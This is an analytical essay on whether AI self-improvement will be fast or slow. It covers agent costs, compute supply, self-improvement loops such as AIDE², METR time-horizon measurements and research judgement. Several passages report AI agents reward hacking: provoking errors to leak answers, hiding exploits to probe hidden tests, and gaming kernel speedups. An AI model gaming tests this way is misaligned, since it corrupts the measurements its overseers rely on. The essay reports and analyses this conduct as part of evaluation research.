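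Anthropic reports that the time horizons of AI agents have been doubling every four months. At that rate, they grow eightfold in a year, and so does the length of task at which an agent stops being worth its price. The cost argument holds only if this trend stops, so it depends more on what agents can do than on what they cost.

The model also assumes that the agent starts over after every failure. On a 5h task, five times as long as its horizon, the agent succeeds once in 32 attempts on average, so each success takes 160h of work. If the task is split into five stages and each is checked before the next begins, each stage takes two attempts on average and the total falls to 10h, plus the time for the checks. Programmers can often split work like this. Researchers sometimes can't, because they may not find out that a direction was wrong until they have followed it to the end. The argument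 still largely applies to that kind of research.

### How many agents the world can run

The price of running agents also depends on how many the world's chips can support. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, a November 2026 analysis for Epoch, that this capacity grew 4.6 times while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. The estimate combines chip sales with an index from *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) that accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as calculating speed. The index suits agents because a chip generating output spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. Newer chips account for most of the difference between the two growth rates, and Epoch expects the pace to slow.

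Demand seems to be growing faster still. In May 2026 Epoch estimated that supply was growing 3.4 times a year, and compared this with roughly tenfold annual growth in the number of tokens processed by Google and by the industry as a whole. Even if capacity grew 4.6 times a year, tenfold growth in demand would outpace it by a factor of two annually. Prices would then have to rise, or users would have to settle for smaller models. Epoch calls its estimates highly uncertain, partly because the size of the models can't be inferred from a count of the tokens they produced.

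Memory is a particular worry because, if it stays scarce, the price of long agent runs could stop falling while short chats keep getting cheaper. Agents with long transcripts depend more than most uses of AI on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor. In March 2026, Venkat Somala reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that this memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor were the bottlenecks in making AI chips in 2025, rather than the processors themselves.

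### An $18,000 research project

In April 2026 Anthropic published a study that allows a rough comparison between agents and human researchers on the same AI safety problem, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored each solution on a scale that ran from the weak supervisor's performance on its own to the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers.

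Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap between floor and ceiling in about a week. A group of Claude agents then worked on the same problem in parallel, proposing and testing hypotheses and sharing their findings. They recovered 97% of the gap in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing.

That is $22.50 per agent-hour, less than a fifth of Ord's $120 for a software engineer. But an agent-hour isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's work. If the two researchers worked 40 hours each, the agents worked ten times as many hours. At $120 an hour, the researchers would have cost $9,600, so the agents cost almost twice as much for about four times the result.

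A fairer test would give both sides the same budget. At $120 an hour, the $18,000 would have paid for 150 hours of human work, or nearly two weeks for the two researchers. To match the agents, the researchers would have had to gain more than three times as much in the second week as in the first. That seems unlikely, though research often starts slowly. The comparison also favours the humans because it leaves out any computing they used, and because people who do AI research at a frontier company often cost far more than $120 an hour.

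The result's limits matter more than the arithmetic. The agents' findings did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, which gave the agents an easy and reliable way to tell whether an idea had worked. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had no such score, and reviewers rejected both of their papers. When no attempt succeeds, the cost per success has no finite value, however little each attempt costs.

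### Why a company may pay what a university can't

Frontier companies are already spending heavily on agents for their own research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August 2026 the median person in its research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, the list prices that outside developers pay. The person at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000, while Ord's engineer costs $960 for an eight-hour day. Together, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Emberson fitted a trend to the dollar value of this usage and found that it was doubling roughly every month (*Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*).

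A university group that spent $7,000 a day per person would soon run out of money. OpenAI pays only for the chips, electricity and staff behind its own use, which should come to less than the list price. It also covered Steinberger's $1.3 million bill. But this discount shrinks when chips are scarce. If a paying customer would have used the same chips, OpenAI loses that revenue, and its real cost is close to the list price.

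A frontier company also gains more from a good result than an academic group, which would get a published paper. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A discovery that made all that computing 1% more productive would be worth about $100 million a quarter, enough to pay for more than 5,000 projects at $18,000 each, so Anthropic could afford to have nearly all of them fail.

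Speed also affects how much an organization will pay. Ten agents sharing 800 hours of work finish in a little over three days, and a company racing its competitors may be willing to pay twice as much to have the answer this week. Researchers funded by a grant have less reason to pay extra, because finishing early rarely increases the grant.

OpenAI's figures show that present prices aren't stopping it from running agents. The Rundown AI rightly notes that the figures don't establish the return on each dollar of inference. The money may not be well spent, since researchers who don't pay for their own tokens have little reason to save them.

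The present growth in spending can't last long. A company with 1,000 researchers who each used $7,000 of tokens every working day would use about $455 million of tokens in a quarter, under 5% of Anthropic's computing bill. If that usage doubled every month, it would exceed the entire bill in less than five months. Well before then, the company would have to choose between running more agents, training models, testing ideas and serving customers. The limit would then be the number of chips, which is a different argument for slow self-improvement and probably a more durable one.

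### Two numbers to watch

The most direct measure is the ratio of what agents cost per accepted research result to what people would charge for the same result. The agents' cost should include failed attempts, grading and monitoring. In Anthropic's study the agents cost about 1.9 times as much as the researchers but got much further, so at equal quality the ratio may already be below 1 for problems with a clear score. For open-ended research, the latest data come from Kirgis and colleagues, who paid for two papers and got none that reviewers would accept. The cost premise fails for open-ended research once the ratio drops below 1 on work that independent reviewers accept. AI companies could calculate the ratio from their own records. OpenAI's follow-up of November 2026, also titled *Research acceleration*, compares the company's agent usage with labour costs, which covers the spending side.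 Outsiders can commission trials and have experts review the results, as Kirgis and colleagues did, for a few thousand dollars in model credits plus the cost of experiments and reviewers.

The other number is the share of a company's computing power that goes to its own agents. OpenAI's September figures give dollars and hours rather than shares, and the imaginary company above suggests a value under 5%. A reasonable threshold is 10%. At Anthropic's current rate of spending, that would be about $4 billion a year, enough to employ more than 16,000 engineers at $120 an hour. A company that spent that much on agents, when it could have hired those engineers or sold the computing power, would clearly not think agents too expensive. Only the companies can measure this share exactly. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how outsiders estimate the computing power that five leading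 developers use for research and inference. A company could make those estimates much more useful by disclosing how much of its inference serves its own staff.

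## Gains shown only on benchmarks with fixed scores

Affordable agents help a self-improvement loop only if somebody can tell which of their changes are improvements. The sceptic's premise is that AI improves itself only where a program can score the result, that such scores have a maximum, and that the gains don't carry over to open-ended research, where nobody knows how to write a scoring program. A researcher named Yang similarly told Der Spiegel (2026) that people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve, and that AI isn't yet good enough at judging its own results.

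The problem is older than language models. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO could rewrite its own rules of thumb for solving problems. But as Ren and colleagues note, it depended heavily on its user, who had to interpret the output and throw out rules that didn't help.

### Why automatic scoring works

An agent can make progress with automatic scoring even if few of its changes help. Suppose one change in 50 helps. If a program can test each change in five minutes, the agent finds an improvement about every four hours. If a person needs a day to judge each change, the same agent finds one about every ten working weeks.

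AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, used a language model to propose changes to a program and an automatic evaluator to score them. The best versions became the starting points for further changes. Chen and colleagues list it among the systems whose discoveries feed back into the infrastructure of AI development, so even then some gains extended beyond benchmark scores.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, from March 2026, is simpler still. An agent freely edits one file of training code, trains a small model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the score improves. According to *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the loop ran 700 experiments on Karpathy's own code, or about two and a half days of computing. In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) are unimpressed, citing a comparison in which the agent's edits behaved like a search for good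 settings, such as the learning rate, and did worse than two classical search algorithms that use no language model.

Chen and colleagues rank the signals that can drive a self-improvement loop, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's opinion of its own work at the bottom, and find that self-improvement is strongest with signals near the top. Without outside feedback, models largely fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse. The range of tasks a program can score does change, though. About a quarter of the papers in the survey are about building better evaluators, and 82% of those date from 2026.

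### How a fixed test misleads

A loop that tries many changes and keeps the one with the highest score selects partly for luck. Suppose 100 changes have no effect, and the test has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the 100 will look about 2.5 points better than it is. More attempts make this worse, and an agent that sees its scores can also adapt to quirks of the test cases.

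The agent may also raise the score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an agent that deliberately caused errors so that the error messages would contain the answers, then submitted them. It adds that stronger models do more reward hacking and do it less obviously.

Cheating can make a measurement unusable. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model in the summer of 2026, but concluded that it could not produce a robust figure. R&D World reports that the estimate was 11.3 hours if the cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

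### Hiding the test from the agent

One remedy is to judge the agent on data it never sees. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* with AIDE², a two-loop system from Weco AI. In the inner loop, a research agent improves code for tasks such as training a model, solving a combinatorial puzzle or improving another agent's prompts. It sees a public score as it works, but the system grades its final answer on private data. In the outer loop, a second agent reads those grades and rewrites the first agent's code, and the system keeps the rewrite only if the average private grade beats the best so far. Every version has the same token and compute limits per task, so it can't raise its grade by using more of either.

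In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by Weco's production agent, which people had developed over two years. Two more runs kept two and four rewrites. The rising grade alone is weak evidence of improvement. By the arithmetic above, 100 useless rewrites could produce about the same rise if the grades had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.03.

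The better evidence comes from four benchmarks that played no part in the selection. The final agent matched or beat the production agent on all four, including a weather forecasting task unlike anything in the loop. Its changes should also carry over to other tasks. It kept several approaches going at once, where the original had always built on the current best, and it replaced the full history in its prompts with a short summary. That made a typical prompt 7 to 50 times shorter, so the same budget allowed more attempts. However, the agent from step 47 did better than the final one on two of the four benchmarks, so the last two rewrites raised the grade without improving results on every benchmark.

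Reward hacking also fell, although nobody had selected for that. Srikanth and colleagues had the agents speed up kernels, the low-level programs that run on a graphics chip, and then checked whether the speedup held in a real training run. The original agent reward hacked in 55% of 38 cases, the production agent in 39%, and the final agent in 32%. When one task's scoring script was broken, the outer loop repaired it instead of exploiting it. A hidden test seems to help because a trick that works only on the public score earns no credit.

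So gains can carry over to benchmarks other than the one that produced them. But all four outside benchmarks also had automatic scores, so AIDE² provides no evidence about research without such scores.

### Does the improved agent improve faster?

Weco's production agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, wrote all the rewrites during the AIDE² run, so the improved agents had no part in making the next improvement. Srikanth and colleagues therefore added what they call an ignition test. They put the step-47 agent in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the production agent in the same role, giving each three runs of 50 steps.

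The average final grades were 0.780 for the step-47 agent and 0.782 for the production agent. The step-47 agent came close to its final grade after about 20 steps, and the production agent after about 40. But the runs varied so much that Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive, and more runs would have cost too much. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, letting the agent that makes the improvements improve as well did seem to help, though only modestly.

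Scoring well on a benchmark and improving oneself may be different abilities. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found a mismatch between a coding agent's benchmark score and its potential for further self-improvement. A loop that always promotes the top scorer may therefore pass over an agent with more potential to improve.

### A 52-fold speedup and a 10% one

Companies now score their models on tasks that look more like AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) introduced an index of progress towards recursive self-improvement, with tasks that include fixing bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, writing kernels, and improving another model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% on the index, up from 41.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The index is hard to interpret. The four component scores that OpenAI published with it average only 47.3% for Sol, so the index must weight them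 unevenly or include something else. The cheaper Terra model scored 56.3%, close to Sol, and beat it on two of the four components. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), none of the GPT-5.6 models reached OpenAI's "High" threshold for self-improvement.

In one component, NanoGPT, the model must speed up the training of a small language model. Anthropic runs a similar test on each new model. Claude gets code that trains a small model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude appears far superhuman on Anthropic's test, while GPT-5.6 Sol makes hardly any progress on OpenAI's.

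Part of the difference is in the units. Anthropic reports how many times faster the code runs, which has no fixed maximum, while OpenAI reports the share of training time saved, which can't exceed 100%. Code that runs s times faster saves 1 − 1/s of the time, so we can convert each figure to the other scale.

| Test | Who did it | Speedup | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | about 3× | 67% |
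| Anthropic | Skilled researcher, 4–8 hours | about 4× | 75% |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | about 52× | 98% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 1.03× | 2.65% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.11× | 9.69% |
| OpenAI | Best human solution | 3.6× | 72.38% |

On OpenAI's scale, Anthropic's series would have risen from 67% to 98%, leaving almost no room for further gains, even though the code became another 17 times faster. A reader of that chart could easily conclude that progress was about to stop.

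The rest of the difference probably comes from the starting code and the human comparison. Anthropic says the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and warns against reading it as a speedup of real training. It considers the comparison between models more informative than the absolute figure. It also compares Claude with what one researcher does in a working day, while OpenAI uses the best human solution so far. Both companies can be right, because AI has become very good at removing obvious waste from training code but by July 2026 was still far from matching the best human work on NanoGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the next flagship did better than Sol, but cautions that such a small setup doesn't demonstrate the ability to design or operate a frontier training run.

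### When a score stops rising

A model's score can level off because the model has stopped improving or because it has reached the highest score possible on the test. That score may be below full marks if some problems can't be solved. OpenAI dropped two older tests of self-improvement from its system cards. One was becoming saturated, and the other turned out to contain problems that nobody could solve under the test conditions. A model that had solved every solvable problem on the second test would still have scored below full marks and seemed to have stopped improving.

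New test cases can help separate the explanations. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on it and Sol 78.5%. On a version that OpenAI built from flaws of the previous three months, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. Astra's score was about 1.3 times Sol's on the old test and about seven times Sol's on the new one. Both models scored much lower on the new test, perhaps because the older flaws had appeared in their training data.

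Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, prove a simple theorem about this kind of levelling off. Let V₀ be the quality of an agent's first draft on a scale from 0 to 1, and let η₁, η₂ and so on be the gains from each later round of revision. Quality can't exceed 1, so

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V₀,

and the gains must shrink towards zero. An agent that starts at 0.7 has 0.3 left to gain, which is enough for 30 rounds of 0.01 each and no more. Nothing in the proof depends on how capable the agent is. Any agent's curve will flatten on a test with a maximum score, so the flattening by itself is no evidence that its ability has peaked.

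The paper's main argument concerns a lower ceiling, B, the best result the agent can reach with its present tools and tests. While B stays fixed, the total gain can't exceed B − V₀. But suppose the agent writes a script to test one part of a program in isolation and keeps it for later rounds. It can now check changes it couldn't check before, so B may rise even without retraining the model. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that an auditor should watch for changes to the scaffold as well as the model.

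This conclusion depends on three assumptions that the paper states but doesn't prove. The first is that rewriting the scaffold lets the agent reach new results, rather than only reach the same ones sooner. The second is that a model with frozen weights has a limit that no scaffold can raise. The third is that quality has a maximum, which is true of a test score but may not be true of research. The paper also goes slightly too far in suggesting that an agent whose gains keep shrinking must level off. If there is no maximum, gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on shrink towards zero, but their total eventually passes any number, though very slowly (the first 10,000 gains add up to about 9.8).

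The paper's data fit the theorem but can't confirm the explanation. When Claude Sonnet revised its own fixes for 55 real software bugs, the average gain per round fell from 0.156 to 0.068 to 0.029. Some of that fall was automatic, because tasks the model had already solved couldn't add to the gain. In 401 real sessions of AI-assisted programming, the amount of code changed also tended to fall from one commit to the next. But 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools show the same pattern, so it may just be how editing works.

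Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment to settle this but haven't run it. It would keep the model fixed and give it first no tools, then the ability to run tests, then code search, and finally the ability to write and keep its own tools. If the share of tasks the model can solve in many attempts stays flat throughout, tools like these don't raise the ceiling. The experiment would cost little compared with training a model, and we would learn more from it than from another benchmark record.

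### Tuning a run or changing how a model learns

A better training algorithm would benefit every later model, so whether agents can design one matters for self-improvement. Chi and colleagues built AI4AI-Bench to test this, using ten research codebases, each with a different kind of algorithm for training or modifying a model. An agent gets four hours on one Nvidia B300 chip to improve the algorithm, and can check its ideas against a quick approximate measure. The team then runs the code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scores the resulting model with an evaluator that the agent can't reach. Matching the original algorithm earns 0.1, and the best possible value on the metric earns 1.0.

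Six AI systems averaged 0.166 over 290 attempts. The best, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. In 124 attempts, the agent did worse than the original algorithm or produced nothing usable.

Of the 263 submissions with changes that Chi and colleagues could classify, 141 changed only details of the training run, such as its length, its learning rate or which saved version of the model to keep. The other 122 changed how the model learns, such as the objective it optimises or the data it trains on. These 122 averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the other 141. Stronger systems were more likely to change how the model learns, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the changes themselves.

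Much of this seemingly good evidence for the sceptic depends on how long the user lets the agents think. At the lowest level of reasoning effort, 8% of submissions changed how the model learns. At the highest level, 64% did, and the average score roughly doubled, from 0.094 to 0.196.

The low scores are also less bad than they look, because no real model could score 1.0 on some of the tasks. One task measures perplexity, a model's uncertainty about the next piece of text, and a perfect score would require predicting every word with certainty. Chi and colleagues didn't test human researchers, so nobody knows what a good one would score in the same four hours.

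Some agents did build their own tools. On a task that combines 72 trained models into one, an agent cut the time needed to test a combination from about 190 seconds to 0.38. This is the kind of step that Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues have in mind, but no submission on that task raised accuracy by more than 1.5 percentage points. The biggest success came on a puzzle task, where several agents got a perfect score by replacing trial-and-error learning with imitation of the best moves. This was possible because a program can work out the best moves in that puzzle, but researchers with an open question have no such program to imitate.

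### Tests outside the loop

The first thing to watch is whether gains carry over to tasks withheld from the self-improvement loop. The premise has already failed for tasks with automatic scores. AIDE²'s gains carried over to all four outside benchmarks, and most of the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains carried over to Polyglot. Neither experiment tried research that only people can judge. To test this, expert reviewers could compare the original and improved agents' answers to the same open questions and choose the better one without knowing which agent wrote it. If they preferred the improved agent's answer in at least 60 of 100 pairs, the premise would fail for this kind of research too. Any group with access to both agents and enough reviewers could run the test.

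Gains must also survive in full-sized models, and the findings of Anthropic's $18,000 safety project did not meet this condition. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes work on a real product, though most of the configuration already existed from Sol's own training. An OpenAI employee said that adapting it would otherwise have taken two researchers perhaps two extra weeks. The work was useful engineering, but it did not produce a new method. A reasonable threshold is that at least half of the average gain survives in production, measured over ten or more methods that agents discover on small models. Only the AI companies can measure this, so outsiders depend on what they publish.

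The third measurement is whether an improved system is better at making the next improvement. In the ignition test, the latest such measurement, the gain was about zero. The premise would fail if an improved agent beat its predecessor at making improvements by more than the variation between runs, and its own successor then did the same. Two steps are needed because one could be luck. Weco or any well-funded laboratory could repeat the test with more runs, which will get easier as inference becomes cheaper.

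## Long tasks and the choice of research questions

An agent can pass every test that a program can score and still be a poor researcher. On a long project, it may forget what it has ruled out or build on an early mistake. Or it may work steadily for weeks on a question that wasn't worth asking. These faults are separate premises, though people who doubt fast self-improvement often mention them together. Greater reliability would fix only the first.

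In the trial by Kirgis and colleagues, reviewers rejected two papers. Poor judgement seems to have caused both failures, since the agents did all the engineering but gave up their most ambitious targets early. Someone who knew only that the projects had failed could have blamed either poor judgement or poor engineering.

### How METR measures a long task

The best-known figures on long tasks are METR's time horizons. METR times professionals with about five years' experience on average as they do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful professionals' times. Agents attempt each task six times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a fitted curve predicts an agent's chance of success from the length of the task, and the 50% time horizon is the length at which that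 chance is 50%.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can keep working. An agent that succeeds at a two-hour task typically finishes in far less than two hours. The people METR times are new to the project, so an employee who already knew the code would often need less time than METR's figure.

The curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to the METR results quoted by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two points put b at about 0.8. If the same curve held at higher reliability, GPT-5's 90% horizon would be about 9 minutes and its 99% horizon about 30 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would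 take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

Which horizon matters depends on how easily someone can spot a failure. If a test reveals the failure at once, an agent that succeeds half the time is useful, because it can try again. But a failed research project can look like a finding, and in that case a 50% success rate is far too low.

### Small errors over many steps

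A common explanation for why long tasks are harder is that errors compound. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI, lists this among the reasons that reliability matters. Suppose a project takes 1,000 steps and an agent gets each one right 99.9% of the time. Its chance of getting them all right is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. At 99.99% per step the chance is about 90%, and at 99% it is about 1 in 23,000.

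This calculation assumes that a single error ruins the project. People make mistakes throughout long projects and finish anyway, because they notice most of them in time. If the agent catches and repairs a share c of its errors, its chance of success becomes

(1 − 0.001 × (1 − c))^1000.

Catching nine errors in ten raises the chance of completing the task from 37% to 90%, the same improvement as making a tenth as many errors. Programmers have tests that catch many errors, but a researcher who misreads an early experiment may not find out for months.

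METR's results for GPT-5 don't fit the simplest version of the compounding argument, which assumes that an agent is equally likely to go wrong in every minute of a task. Under that assumption, GPT-5's 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR measured 25 minutes. For tasks five times as long as the 50% horizon, that assumption implies a 3% success rate, while the fitted curve gives about 21%.

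The likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ a lot. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. An agent that always fails a task probably lacks some ability the task requires, and a newer model that has the ability may succeed straight away. The cost model in *Agent economics* assumes constant risk, so it is too pessimistic about some long tasks and too optimistic about others, which an agent will fail no matter how many attempts a company pays for.

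### From seven months to under four

METR originally found that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, pointed out that newer models were improving much faster, with horizons doubling about every three and a half months, or growing tenfold a year. It suggested that the growth of reinforcement learning might explain this, and guessed that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once such training took up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets.

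The slowdown had not happened by November. On 20 November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), which included much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

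That is faster than even well-informed people expected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours, which is roughly a working week. A company researcher told Field and colleagues in 2025 that reaching 40 hours might take another five doublings, and it took little more than a year.

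If the trend continues, a 40-hour horizon will grow to 160 hours, a working month, in about seven months, or by the middle of 2027. AISI had projected month-long tasks by 2030, using the old seven-month doubling time.

Some of the earlier speed came from the way METR measures length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI than shorter ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

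In Anthropic's own examples, only the first of two increases benefited from this easy stretch. Claude Opus 3 managed four-minute tasks in March 2024, and a year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of an hour and a half, a 22-fold increase. A year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks, an eightfold increase. That is still a doubling every four months, so the faster trend doesn't depend on the easy stretch.

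### Running out of long tasks

The horizons of the best models are much less certain than the trend. The task suite that METR (2026) introduced in January had 31 tasks longer than eight hours, but METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. Cotra, who now works at METR, reports that the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the model was close to saturating the suite. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

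Adding longer tasks is expensive. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work. At Ord's rate of $120 an hour, that would cost $384,000, before allowing for people who give up. Cheating by models adds to the uncertainty. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid exploits in intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests.

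*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for errors in METR's figures for how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could plausibly be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people. If it had, hard tasks would look shorter than they are, because stronger people finish sooner, and progress would look slower than it was. A sceptic therefore has good reason to doubt that the best horizon is exactly 40 hours, but much less reason to doubt that horizons are growing quickly.

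### A week on the test, minutes at work

The stronger objection is that METR's main suite consists of self-contained tasks whose answers a program can check. METR itself found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that, according to OpenAI's internal data, the company's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. That puts the 50% horizon on OpenAI's own research at around a few hours, far below a working week. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference.

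The difference is greater still at 80% success. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares companies' internal results with an estimate, extrapolated from METR's data, that the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September. The estimate is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which makes those horizons about 12 and 9 minutes. Part of the difference arises because the estimate describes the best models available, which weren't necessarily the ones the companies tested. When Naam matched the models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41, which are still very large. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

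Critics have objected to Naam that some requests at work are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete. Such requests can greatly shorten an agent's 80% horizon. If 15% of tasks at every length were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the remaining tasks to reach 80% overall. On GPT-5's curve from METR's tests, these impossible tasks would cut the 80% horizon from 25 minutes to less than 5, but the 50% horizon only from 137 minutes to about 88.

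Bad requests may therefore contribute as much to OpenAI's 12-minute horizon as agents losing track of the task. Whatever the cause, a company that wants to leave agents alone for a week will at first need someone to sort out the failures. But where bad requests are the cause, clearer instructions, or agents that ask a question before they start, could lengthen the horizon on real work without a more capable model.

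### Choosing the next step

There is much less data on judgement. The main evidence is Anthropic's test on 129 moments when its researchers had taken a detour. The moments came from real sessions between January and March 2026 on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, and Anthropic showed the models only what had happened before the detour. The best model's share of wins rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

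The sample favours the models because every human choice in it had turned out badly. If the same researchers faced the same 129 moments again, with no memory of the first time, they would probably beat their earlier choices quite often too. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison isn't like-for-like and uses the human choice mainly as a fixed baseline.

The second set contains 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, so it has the opposite bias, and the models won only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview, the April model, wins 64% of the time on detours and 20% of the time otherwise, it would beat researchers overall only if more than two-thirds of their decisions were detours. The share is presumably lower at a leading laboratory.

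The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence because both models were tested on the same 129 moments. In a sample that small, a 13-point rise is about twice what chance would typically produce, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Even a model that won every comparison would have shown only that it can choose a good next step, because someone else had already decided that the crashing training run was worth investigating.

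### Choosing the question

METR's November update came closer to testing that larger choice. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, a task in which its staff are experts. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that the staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

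METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. But these grades have no unit, so nobody can use them to calculate a doubling time or how far a model still has to go. The premise about judgement could therefore fail without much warning. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

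One reason to expect slow progress is that good judgement is hard to reward in training. AISI notes that the consequences of many strategic decisions take a long time to appear and are hard to trace to any one choice. A research direction can take months to produce results, and may fail for reasons unrelated to its merit. Anthropic's test suggests a partial solution. A company could hide the ending of an old research session, ask a model what to do next, and grade the answer with hindsight. It could use these grades for training as well as testing, and companies that run many experiments have plenty of old sessions.

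In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Because a person defines the task, a system could meet this definition and still be bad at choosing research problems. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would also work under human supervision.

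Some research questions already come partly from a person and partly from an AI. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists often asked the AI to propose what to investigate when they were exploring research directions, but when they were developing a specific question, they typically supplied the idea and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. A scientist who picks one of ten directions suggested by the AI is choosing only among options the AI generated. All three authors work for OpenAI, and the scientists had signed up for a ChatGPT plan, so the pattern may not be typical of science as a whole.

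Poor judgement also doesn't prevent AI from speeding up research that people direct. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. People were still choosing the research questions during that time. The premise about judgement supports a limit on the total speedup, as in Anthropic's more cautious reading, but gives much less support to the claim that progress will be slow.

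### When people have to check the work

Someone who gives up both premises can still argue that people must check what the agents produce. Human review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, where the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. (The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.)

Suppose a change to a program takes a person eight hours to write and one hour to review. If agents do all the writing, the person can get through nine times as many changes, and faster agents won't raise that number. If an automated reviewer can fully handle three-quarters of the changes, the limit rises to 36 times as many.

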